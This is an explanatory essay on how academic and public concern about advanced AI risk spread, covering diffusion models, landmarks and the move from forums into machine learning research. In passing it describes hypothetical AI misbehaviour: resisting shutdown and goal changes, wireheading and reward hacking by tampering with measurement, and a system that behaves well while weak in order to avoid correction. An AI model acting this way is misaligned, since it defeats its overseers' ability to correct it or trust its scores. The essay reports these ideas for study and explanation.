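# How academic discussion of advanced AI risk spreads and shapes public and expert opinion

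## What the concern is, and what it means for it to spread

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems at least as capable as humans cause a catastrophe, including through loss of human control. The gravest form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For decades the idea circulated among a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. It now has its own research field, AI safety, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, mainly capable ones that pursue unintended goals or that people misuse. It also comes up in opinion polls and parliamentary speeches. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They describe a debate that moved from expert circles to the front of public discussion, and they are critical of much of what they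 read.

Social scientists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of an idea or practice through a population over time. Tracing the diffusion of this idea takes care, because people can discuss the subject without accepting the claim.

### The concern in its plainest form

The concern is that developers could build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, including planning, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. These systems would pursue goals their developers did not intend, and by the time anyone noticed, people would no longer be able to correct the systems or switch them off.

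A system's goals can differ from its developers' goals because developers seldom have a formula for what they want. Instead, they choose a measurable stand-in, called the objective or reward, and train the system to score well on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary cleaning robot to show how the stand-in can fail. If the reward is for an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its vision so that it finds none. If the reward is only for moving a box across a room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, since the reward doesn't take the vase into account.

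An office robot that blinds itself is a nuisance, but somebody can turn it off and rewrite its reward. The argument about advanced systems is that this remedy works less well as they become more capable. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself, acquire resources and keep others from altering the goal, even if nobody builds in a wish to survive. A system that somebody has dismantled or reprogrammed will not achieve its original goal. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a 1970 passage in which the British statistician I. J. Good had already considered the off switch. In that passage, the machine recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, and eventually replaces them with robots.

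Official definitions concentrate on the last step, the loss of control itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that nobody could reliably shut down would meet the European definition even if it had done nothing wrong so far. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates human loss of control from any gain of control by machines, because enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without machines gaining it. Two people who say they worry about "loss of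 control" may therefore have different events in mind.

The Singapore document reports growing evidence that AI systems have capabilities that could undermine control, but it judges present capabilities insufficient for an actual loss of control. It also describes assessing this risk as closer to prediction than to empirical science.

People who reject the concern usually deny one particular part of it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has produced impressive mathematics but doubts that any system has the capability to keep improving itself without human direction. Several speakers catalogued in *Why They Disagree* (2025) instead doubt that humans would lose control, because they expect oversight, shutdown protocols and kill switches to keep working. Others in the collection expect rival AI systems to keep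 one another in check, or advanced systems to find humans too interesting to harm. Evidence that would persuade one of these sceptics might therefore not persuade another.

### Misuse, and harms that already exist

In misuse, the system does what its user wants, which is something harmful such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whereas in loss of control nobody wants the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) roughly follows this division, with chapters on malicious use, malfunctions (covering both loss of control and ordinary unreliability) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

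AI ethics is the study of fairness, accountability and the social harms of systems already in use. Bareis and colleagues give three examples: the power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on those companies' infrastructure, and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. Some researchers in this tradition regard the loss-of-control scenario as unfounded, and argue that it draws money and regulatory attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Others work on both present harms and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the best-known public warning about extinction, supported addressing both, at least in its public statements. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called for action on harms that people already feel.

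Some cases are hard to classify. A person might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would be both misuse and loss of control. AI systems might also gain economic and political influence so gradually that no single moment counts as the loss of control. Anyone who counts papers or codes survey answers has to decide where such cases go, and the decision affects the totals.

### The audiences

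In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) asked how the idea of a singularity would spread. He guessed that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until computer hardware rivalled the brain, and that radical ideas of every kind would become commonplace faster and faster. The idea of a singularity has reached several audiences at different speeds, though Vinge wrote about "the human world view" as though it were one thing.

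Safety specialists, who work on the problem full time at universities, nonprofits and AI companies, are the smallest group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces their field to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Some specialists entered the field because the argument had already persuaded them, so their agreement is poor evidence that it persuades people in general.

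AI researchers as a whole are a much bigger group, and most of them work on something else. Surveys usually define this group by publication. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences. This gives a clear list of names, though Grace and colleagues note that it represents machine learning better than robotics or the rest of AI.

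Officials and journalists mostly learn about the idea from summaries, open letters and conversations with scientists, and they pass it on. In September 2023, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament less than four months after its release. The public hears about the idea from journalists, politicians and social media, and rarely reads research papers. Some people belong to more than one of these audiences. A company researcher, for example, may publish at a conference and later address millions of people online.

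### Working on it, believing it, having it in mind

Topic adoption happens when a researcher starts to publish on a subject, whatever she believes about the size of the risk. Ingrid, an invented researcher, trains image classifiers for hospitals. In 2018 her classifier fails on scans from a new machine, and she starts to publish on robustness, the study of how models behave when their inputs differ from their training data. Robustness is one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed, so anyone who counts safety papers by topic may now count hers, even though she thinks talk of human extinction is absurd.

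Suppose that in 2023, after months of argument with a colleague, a researcher decides that the chance of AI causing human extinction is about 10%. This is a large change in belief, but her papers look the same as before, so it would not show up in a count of safety papers.

A pollster now asks Ingrid what worries her most about AI, and she answers job loss. This is consistent with her putting the chance of extinction at 10%. She thinks job loss is nearly certain and has seen it affect her own students, whereas she doesn't know when extinction might happen or what she could do about it. An issue's salience is how readily it comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's concerns. In September 2026 a warning about extinction fills Ingrid's news feed, and she thinks about it daily for two weeks, but her estimate stays at 10%.

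In real cases too, a paper's argument may not show what its readers or writers believe about extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* invited machine learning researchers into the field on the explicit ground that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". A reader could accept the whole paper and still dismiss the risk of extinction. Yet its first author, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as head of the AI company Anthropic. The paper doesn't show whether he changed his mind in between or held much the same view in 2016 and thought it unhelpful in a technical paper.

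Good's 1970 essay shows that someone can give a concern high priority without thinking it probable. He wanted an association to study the ultraintelligent machine even if the chance of its early arrival was small, because the consequences would be so large. Ingrid's ranking is also an old one. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, listed the fears that computers then aroused. He named unemployment as the one that worried columnists and commentators, and put machines that outdo human intelligence second.

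Good surveys measure these things separately. Grace and colleagues asked how likely an extremely bad outcome was, whether society should give more priority to research on AI's risks, and how much thought respondents had previously given to such topics. Much other evidence bears on only one of the three. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), the September 2026 warning, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post in 2024. Views measure exposure, so they suggest a jump in salience but don't show whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

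Concern can also appear to spread because people become more willing to voice it. According to its preamble, the 2023 statement, covered in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. If it did, some of the apparent spread of belief that year came from people voicing concerns they already held.

### Landmarks

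Accounts of the concern start at different points. Klainerman starts with a 1983 essay by Vinge, while lukeprog's timeline starts with Samuel Butler, who urged war to the death against machines in 1863. The dates below matter most for the history of the academic discussion.

- 1951: Alan Turing writes that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control.
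- 1965: Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
- 1993: Vinge presents his paper on the singularity at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsors.
- 2008: Omohundro's paper on AI drives appears in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.
- 2012–2013: Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, poll four groups of experts on when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and what risks it brings.
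- 2014: Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- May–June 2016: Grace and colleagues run the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts later repeats.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
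- May 2023: leading AI scientists and company heads sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- September 2026: Coxon's resignation brings a surge of public attention.

### How AI research is published

Almost nothing on that list passed peer review at a major machine learning conference. This matters because much of the evidence about the spread of AI safety comes from counting papers, and the result depends on which papers a study counts.

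AI researchers usually release a new paper as a preprint, a manuscript posted on an open server, most often arXiv. The server's moderators screen submissions lightly but do not peer-review them. Researchers may also submit the paper to a conference. In machine learning, the large annual conferences have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. The best known are NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Several reviewers, most of them researchers who also submit papers, read each submission, and the organisers accept a minority. The conferences also host workshops, which are meetings of a day or so on a single theme. Workshops review papers less strictly and often cover newer topics, and many let authors submit the same work to a main conference later.

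The same research can appear as a preprint in spring, at a workshop in summer and in conference proceedings the following year, so a careless count will include it more than once. Other work never gets past the preprint stage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a preprint in 2016, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) still cited it as one, in a reference list that also contains conference papers, a workshop paper and a link to software.

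Bareis and colleagues searched only indexed academic publications, using Scopus and Web of Science. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. They chose peer-reviewed work because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the wider debate. That choice is reasonable for judging the quality of academic argument, but it works poorly for measuring how far an idea has spread, because it leaves out preprints, including the one that gave the field much of its technical agenda. Counting preprints, however, gives unreviewed manuscripts the same weight as peer-reviewed papers.

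## Models of how an idea spreads through a research community

A count of papers shows how fast a topic is growing, but several different processes could produce the same growth. Epidemiologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers have modelled how ideas and behaviour spread, usually while studying other subjects, such as riots, medical treatments or a method of calculation in physics. Their models differ in what passes from one person to the next, which might be a skill, a reason, permission to speak up, or only the knowledge of what someone else chose.

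### Contagion and logistic growth

An idea can spread much as an infection does, through contact with people who already have it. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) tested how far this comparison holds by fitting several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to keep track of long calculations about interacting particles. The diagrams make a good test case because one of the team, the historian David Kaiser, had already reconstructed who learned them from whom in the United States from 1949 to 1954. His records for Japan and the Soviet Union were less detailed.

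The susceptible-infected-recovered model, or SIR, divides a community of N people into S who could take up the idea, I who use it and R who have given it up. Three equations give the rate of change of each group:

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

dR/dt = γI − μR

Here Λ is the number of newcomers per year, μ is the rate at which people leave the community, and γ is the rate at which users drop the idea. The adoption rate β is the number of contacts a person has per year multiplied by the chance that a contact with a user leads to adoption. Multiplying S by I means assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that one meeting can be enough for a person to adopt the idea.

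The idea spreads if the basic reproductive number, R₀ = β/(γ + μ), is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R₀ is the number of people a typical user would win over in a career if nearly everyone else were still susceptible. In the best fit for the United States, β was 0.534 per year, so each user won over about one colleague every two years. The rates of leaving the field and dropping the idea together came to only about 0.0445 per year, so the average user stayed active for about 22 years. These rates give an R₀ of 12, which is large because physicists have long careers, not because the contact rate was unusually high.

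The exact value of R₀ is unreliable. From the same American data, a model with a period of apprenticeship gives a best-fit R₀ of 38, and one that adds a group of sceptics gives 18. The ranking is more reliable, since Japan has the highest R₀ in all three models. Japanese physicists had just founded a new research group with a newsletter that circulated the technique.

The model with sceptics fitted best, and some physicists did resist the diagrams. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his seminar and told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. In the simplest model with sceptics, users and sceptics compete for newcomers, and neither side converts the other. The side that recruits faster eventually takes over completely, but this takes about β/(β − b) generations of researchers, where β is the users' recruitment rate and b is the sceptics'. If β is 0.5 and b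 is 0.4, that is five generations. The model fitted the six years of data about equally well whichever side eventually won, so Bettencourt and colleagues constrained it to make the diagrams win, as they had in history.

Two facts from Kaiser's records are relevant to any count of AI safety papers. More than 80% of early users of the diagrams in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they began, since most older physicists didn't retrain. And the team had to count users by going through journals page by page, because some authors cited the founding papers without using the diagrams, while others used the diagrams without citing the papers. The team measured the uptake of a tool, which is closer to topic adoption than to belief change. Physicists who learned the diagrams could do calculations that had defeated others, but researchers get no such benefit from raising their estimate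 of extinction risk.

If nobody enters, leaves or drops the idea, the equations reduce to a single one. Everyone who isn't yet a user is susceptible, so S = N − I, and the second equation becomes dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N). This is the logistic curve. For the share s of papers on a topic, it is usually written

ds/dt = r s (1 − s/K)

where r is the growth rate while the topic is still rare and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at half the ceiling.

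Suppose 1% of a conference's papers concern some topic, the growth rate r is 0.7 per year and the ceiling K is 20%. The share rises to 1.9% after one year, 3.5% after two, 9.3% after four and 15.6% after six. If K is 60% instead, the share is only slightly higher after two years, at 3.9%, but reaches 31.8% after six. Early data therefore give a fair idea of r but almost none of K, which is a problem for forecasts made by fitting the curve to conference papers.

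The number of potential adopters can also grow. Adoption had not levelled off in any of the three countries when the records ended, partly because American graduate enrolment in physics was doubling about every six years and partly because physicists were finding uses for the diagrams in new fields.

### Thresholds and complex contagion

A person may learn a technique from one colleague, but is less likely to join a strike because one colleague has joined, since the risk to each striker falls as the number of strikers grows. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

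Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot if one other person does, one will riot if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone who needs two others replaces the person who needs only one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

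In general, if r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. If 60% have joined, the next round includes exactly those people whose thresholds are 60% or below. The outcome depends on the whole spread of thresholds, so the average may be a poor guide to it.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk looks like an attempt to meet people's thresholds for speaking publicly. A public list of eminent signatories increases the number of visible adopters, so anyone who was waiting for that many can then speak. By the same logic, a quiet field might contain many worried people who are each waiting for a few others to go first.

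*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) adds adoption thresholds to a model of a social network. In its terms, a contagion is complex if a person needs at least two different sources before adopting. In a simple contagion that passes on with probability P at each meeting, the chance of adoption after E meetings is 1 − (1 − P)^E, so ten meetings with one enthusiast at P = 0.1 give a 65% chance. If the threshold is two people, those ten meetings give no chance of adoption, because repeated contact with one source doesn't count.

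People might need to hear an idea from more than one source before they adopt it, for several reasons. A strange claim is more credible from two people who don't seem to have copied each other. Early adopters risk looking like cranks, and that risk falls as more people join them. Some choices are also worthwhile only when others make them too, so a student might reasonably avoid a topic that no reviewer at the main conferences understands.

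Suppose everyone in a safety group works on a topic and nobody in a neighbouring computer vision group does. If researchers need only one adopting contact to take up the topic, a single joint project can carry it across. If they need two, a threshold of two, the topic can still cross through three links. Two safety researchers work with Mei in the vision group, so she adopts it. A third works with her colleague Tomás, who now has two adopting contacts, the safety researcher and Mei. After that, anyone who works closely with both Mei and Tomás can follow. On the simple ring-shaped network that Centola and Macy analyse, a threshold of *a* requires a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, which is three for a threshold of two and six for a threshold of three.

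Members of a tightly knit group get plenty of reinforcement for an idea because their contacts know one another, but the idea may saturate the group and spread no further. In simulations with 40,000 people on a grid, replacing a moderate share of local links with random distant ones sometimes helped an idea with a low threshold to spread. Above a critical share, the idea abruptly failed to spread at all.

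*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) changes the assumptions modestly and supports nearly the opposite advice. If people sometimes adopt an idea when fewer of their contacts have adopted it than their threshold requires, distant links speed up its spread. The dispute therefore depends on how often people act on a single source. A researcher might well read a paper because one acquaintance recommended it, but she would probably want more of her peers to do the same before she redirected her career. If so, the few people who connect AI safety with AI ethics, two fields whose researchers mostly write with their own side, could spread awareness of an argument much more easily than commitment to it.

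Threshold models predict that a topic will be common in one group and almost absent from the next, and that its spread will jump after long quiet periods. Total counts can hide these patterns because simple and complex contagions both tend to produce S-shaped curves.

### Information cascades

In 1969 the psychologists Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz had assistants stare upward at nothing, and crowds gathered and stared too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) cites this as an early example of social learning. It was reasonable for bystanders to copy the assistants, since people who stare at the sky usually have a reason.

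*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible inference of this kind can go wrong. In an informational cascade, a person does best to copy those who chose before her, regardless of her own information.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a worry is well founded, and the two answers are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three, and can see earlier researchers' verdicts but not their evidence. A researcher who finds the evidence for the two answers exactly balanced follows her own piece.

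The first researcher says yes, so everyone can infer that her evidence pointed to yes, which makes the odds 2:1 in favour. The second also says yes. He would have said no if his evidence had pointed that way, so his verdict doubles the odds to 4:1. The third researcher's evidence points to no, which halves the odds for her to 2:1, so she still says yes. She would have said yes with either kind of evidence, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same 4:1 odds as she did and also says yes. Everyone after him does the same, so even a thousand verdicts would reveal only the first two researchers' evidence.

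The first two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer. In the original model, a researcher whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, which makes the second verdict less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to 2/7, or 29%. A lone researcher with no one to copy would be wrong 33% of the time, which is only slightly worse. If a hundred researchers pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

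Cascades are also easy to break. One contrary public finding, no more reliable than a single researcher's private evidence, would cut the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person with contrary private evidence would then be at even odds and would follow their own evidence. Conformity that comes from fear of punishment or a wish to fit in tends to grow stronger the longer it lasts, so a consensus that collapses after one modest result was probably a cascade.

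The same reasoning can also lead researchers to reject an idea. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already turned a paper down and reasonably leans towards rejecting it too. For decades few academics wrote about AI catastrophe, and a newcomer could have concluded that others had examined the idea and dismissed it, even if hardly anyone had looked into it.

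How far these models apply to AI risk depends on whether people see the evidence behind others' conclusions or only the conclusions. A cascade can form when people see only conclusions, as in a list of signatures or a headline about what experts think. A research paper gives its reasons, so a community that reads and checks them can correct an early mistake. A thousand signatures amount to a thousand judgements only if the signatories made up their minds separately, and the list doesn't show whether they did.

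### Shared evidence and prestige

Even researchers who share all their evidence can settle on a wrong answer. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* opens with an example in which four medical researchers are considering a new treatment. Further work on the old treatment would reveal nothing about the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

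The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it by chance. Each result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When the four researchers share the results, their probabilities that the treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody is above one half, so nobody runs another test, and they permanently abandon the better treatment. This happens 16% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would still have been about 0.56, and she would have run another test.

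Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, the group found the truth more often than when everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. With fewer links, a run of unlucky results reached fewer people, so somebody was usually still testing the unpopular option.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of fewer links is not robust to changes in the model's parameters, so it would be rash to conclude that scientists should talk less. The trap also requires that people stop producing evidence once they lose interest, which is only partly true for AI. Researchers who dismiss the risk will still see new AI models, because companies release them regardless. But if most of the field dismisses the risk, few people will run the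 experiments that could show whether those models resist correction.

The models so far do little to explain where an idea starts. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, followed five research topics through the 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science. They counted a topic as adopted once a member of the department published on it, and checked whether that person was a new hire who already worked on the topic or an existing member. Of 241 adoptions, 88 came through hiring, and in 81% of those 88 the new hire brought the topic from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

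The 81% is less striking than it sounds. Only about 12% of computer science faculty work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, so almost any idea that new hires carry will move to less prestigious universities. Morgan and colleagues' comparison with chance is more informative. When they shuffled paper titles at random, hiring accounted for 21% of departments' adoptions of mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions and similar systems, compared with 48% in the real data. For deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, the figures were 34% and 35%, which suggests it was so popular that existing staff took it up without waiting for new colleagues.

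They also simulated ideas that pass along each hiring link with probability p, which stands for the quality of the idea. An idea with a high p spread widely from almost anywhere. Weaker ideas depended much more on a prestigious start. The results roughly follow an adjusted probability,

p* = −p / log(1 − d)

where d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of universities, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. Two ideas with the same p* reach about the same share of departments. An idea from the fifth tenth therefore needs a p about 6.6 times as high as one from the top tenth. Adding random jumps between universities, to represent conferences and social media, barely reduced the advantage of the top departments.

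In this model, "quality" means only how easily an idea spreads, so a catchy but false idea would count as high quality. The hiring network also leaves out companies and nonprofits, where many AI safety specialists work. Still, the model makes the testable prediction that a topic should appear first in prestigious departments and then wherever their graduates find jobs.

### Four explanations for growing concern

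A rising curve of concern about advanced AI is consistent with at least four explanations. People may have found the arguments convincing, reacted to what AI systems can do, or followed their colleagues. Money and jobs may also have drawn in new people who were already worried. This would be a composition effect, in which a group's average opinion changes because its membership does. These explanations can easily work together. For example, an impressive new system may attract funding that pays for students, who then persuade their friends.

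Some kinds of data are better than others at distinguishing these explanations. If researchers answer the same questions several years apart, a composition effect can't explain changes in their individual answers. If an experimenter randomly chooses who reads an argument, news and friends should affect both groups alike. A single survey or a count of papers has neither advantage. For each explanation, the table gives a prediction that would not follow from any of the others acting alone.

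| Explanation | How concern grows | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | People meet a reason they hadn't considered and find it convincing. | People whom an experimenter picks at random to read the argument become more concerned than those who don't read it, even with no news about AI and no information about who agrees. A weak argument for the same conclusion moves them less, and a good rebuttal moves them back. |
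| Response to evidence about AI systems | People see what systems can do, or how they fail, and revise their estimates. | Groups with little contact shift at about the same time, soon after a new result. Concern falls if systems turn out weaker or easier to control than people expected. |
| Social influence | People follow colleagues, friends or prestigious figures. | Among people who have seen the same arguments and evidence, those whose contacts have shifted are more likely to shift next. Hiding other people's views removes the effect. If the cause is a cascade, one modest public finding can reverse it. |
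| Funding and recruitment | Grants and jobs bring in newcomers, and some established researchers change topic for the money. | The average rises although individuals who answer twice give the same answers. New papers come mainly from newcomers and grant holders, and their number falls when the money stops, even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. |

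## How the idea moved from forums and philosophy into academic research

Academics largely ignored Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion, although he was an eminent academic himself. Chalmers (2010) writes in *The Singularity* that later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off. Over the following years, scholarly publications, a technical agenda and paid jobs developed around the argument, and working on it became respectable well before most AI researchers agreed with it.

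### Arguments in scholarly form

In March 2008, Omohundro had ten minutes to present his argument about AI drives at a workshop in Memphis held just after the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Omohundro starts from a point in economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Omohundro expects an AI system that can inspect and rewrite its own program to remove faults that cause such losses, even ones nobody has exploited yet, and so become an expected utility maximiser.

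The chess robot's score depends only on chess and doesn't account for harm to anyone else. The robot therefore has the same reasons as any other maximiser to resist being switched off, protect its goal and acquire resources.

Omohundro also discussed wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. If a chess-playing robot's score is the number in a memory register that counts its wins, the robot can get the highest score by increasing that number directly instead of playing chess.

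The argument is weakest when it applies the theorem to the robot. The theorem describes an agent without exploitable inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that engineers will build one or that repairing every fault would be worthwhile for a real system. Mark Waser raised a different objection the same year. He argued that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable ones less of a threat.

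Omohundro's first listeners were people who already hoped to build general AI, a small group on the edge of the field. Other readers came to his paper on basic AI drives indirectly. Chalmers cited it in 2010, and Bostrom discussed it in his 2014 book. By 2016, a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference, had published a mathematical model of the drives. In 2018, a blogger at Utrecht University found the paper through a Vox article and dismissed its claims in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*.

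Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to think further about the subject. He stated the argument as premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as humans, before long.
2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon after.
3. If so, there will be AI far more intelligent than any human soon after that.

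Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

A critic now had to say which premise was false. The third might be, because improvements might bring diminishing returns. If the first generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next 5% more than the first, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers took this objection seriously but thought lack of motivation was a likelier obstacle, since people or the machines themselves might choose not to build the next generation. When he put the question to cadets and staff at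 West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States wouldn't hold back, because a foreign power might then get there first.

Chalmers wrote that he wanted to bring these themes to philosophers and scientists, and they responded. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published the article, ran a symposium on it, and in his reply, *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) thanks contributors for 26 pieces. He also presented the argument in a public lecture at Oxford, which the Oxford Martin School advertised as covering strategies for "ensuring a good outcome". On how to give AI systems good values, a footnote in the article refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length web document from the Singularity Institute and part of a literature that the philosophy profession had ignored. Chalmers says the document treats most of the issues in much greater depth.

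Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence* (2014), and a 2003 philosophy paper of his had already popularised the example of an AI system that turns everything into paperclips. The book combines Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's drives with two further claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system won't become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. If that is right, Waser's objection fails. The second is that a system that expects people to correct it has reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of what it will do later.

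The book became a bestseller, and effective altruists treated it as essential reading. Many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy. It was harder to dismiss Stuart Russell on those grounds, because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. He had raised similar concerns at an AI conference in 2013. David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, was entering the field at about that time. He recalls that the deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI.

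### Five engineering problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was harder to dismiss because it came from researchers working on modern machine learning at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues mention MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a short passage on the "Futurist Community", and describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. Some of the futurists' concerns nevertheless reappear among the paper's five problems.

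| Problem | The office cleaning robot | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route. | Close to Omohundro's claim that a system will pursue its goal at other people's expense |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess with something it can't see through. | A generalisation of wireheading, as Amodei and colleagues say themselves |
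| Scalable oversight | It must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can't keep asking people. | Related to the worry about supervising very capable systems, recast as a problem of cost |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. | Mostly from existing machine learning research |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office. | Mostly from existing machine learning research and statistics |

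The argument about reward hacking changed little as it moved into academic research. Omohundro's chess robot increases its win counter without playing, and the cleaning robot disables its own camera so that it sees no mess. Both systems raise their scores by interfering with the measurement. The difference is that a graduate student can build a small version of the cleaning robot and test remedies on it.

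Side effects were harder to turn into a research problem. An obvious remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the office's current state s_i and its starting state s_0. A robot with this penalty would try to prevent every change, including changes that other people make, so Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. That baseline is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly goes passive while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

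"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers a penalty on influence, which is closer to Omohundro's point about resources. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, which is roughly the greatest number of bits of information that a system's actions could convey to its future surroundings. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, since the system can either press it or not. A robot penalized for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove its option of breaking it later. Neither idea worked as proposed, but machine learning researchers could now see the flaws and try to improve on them.

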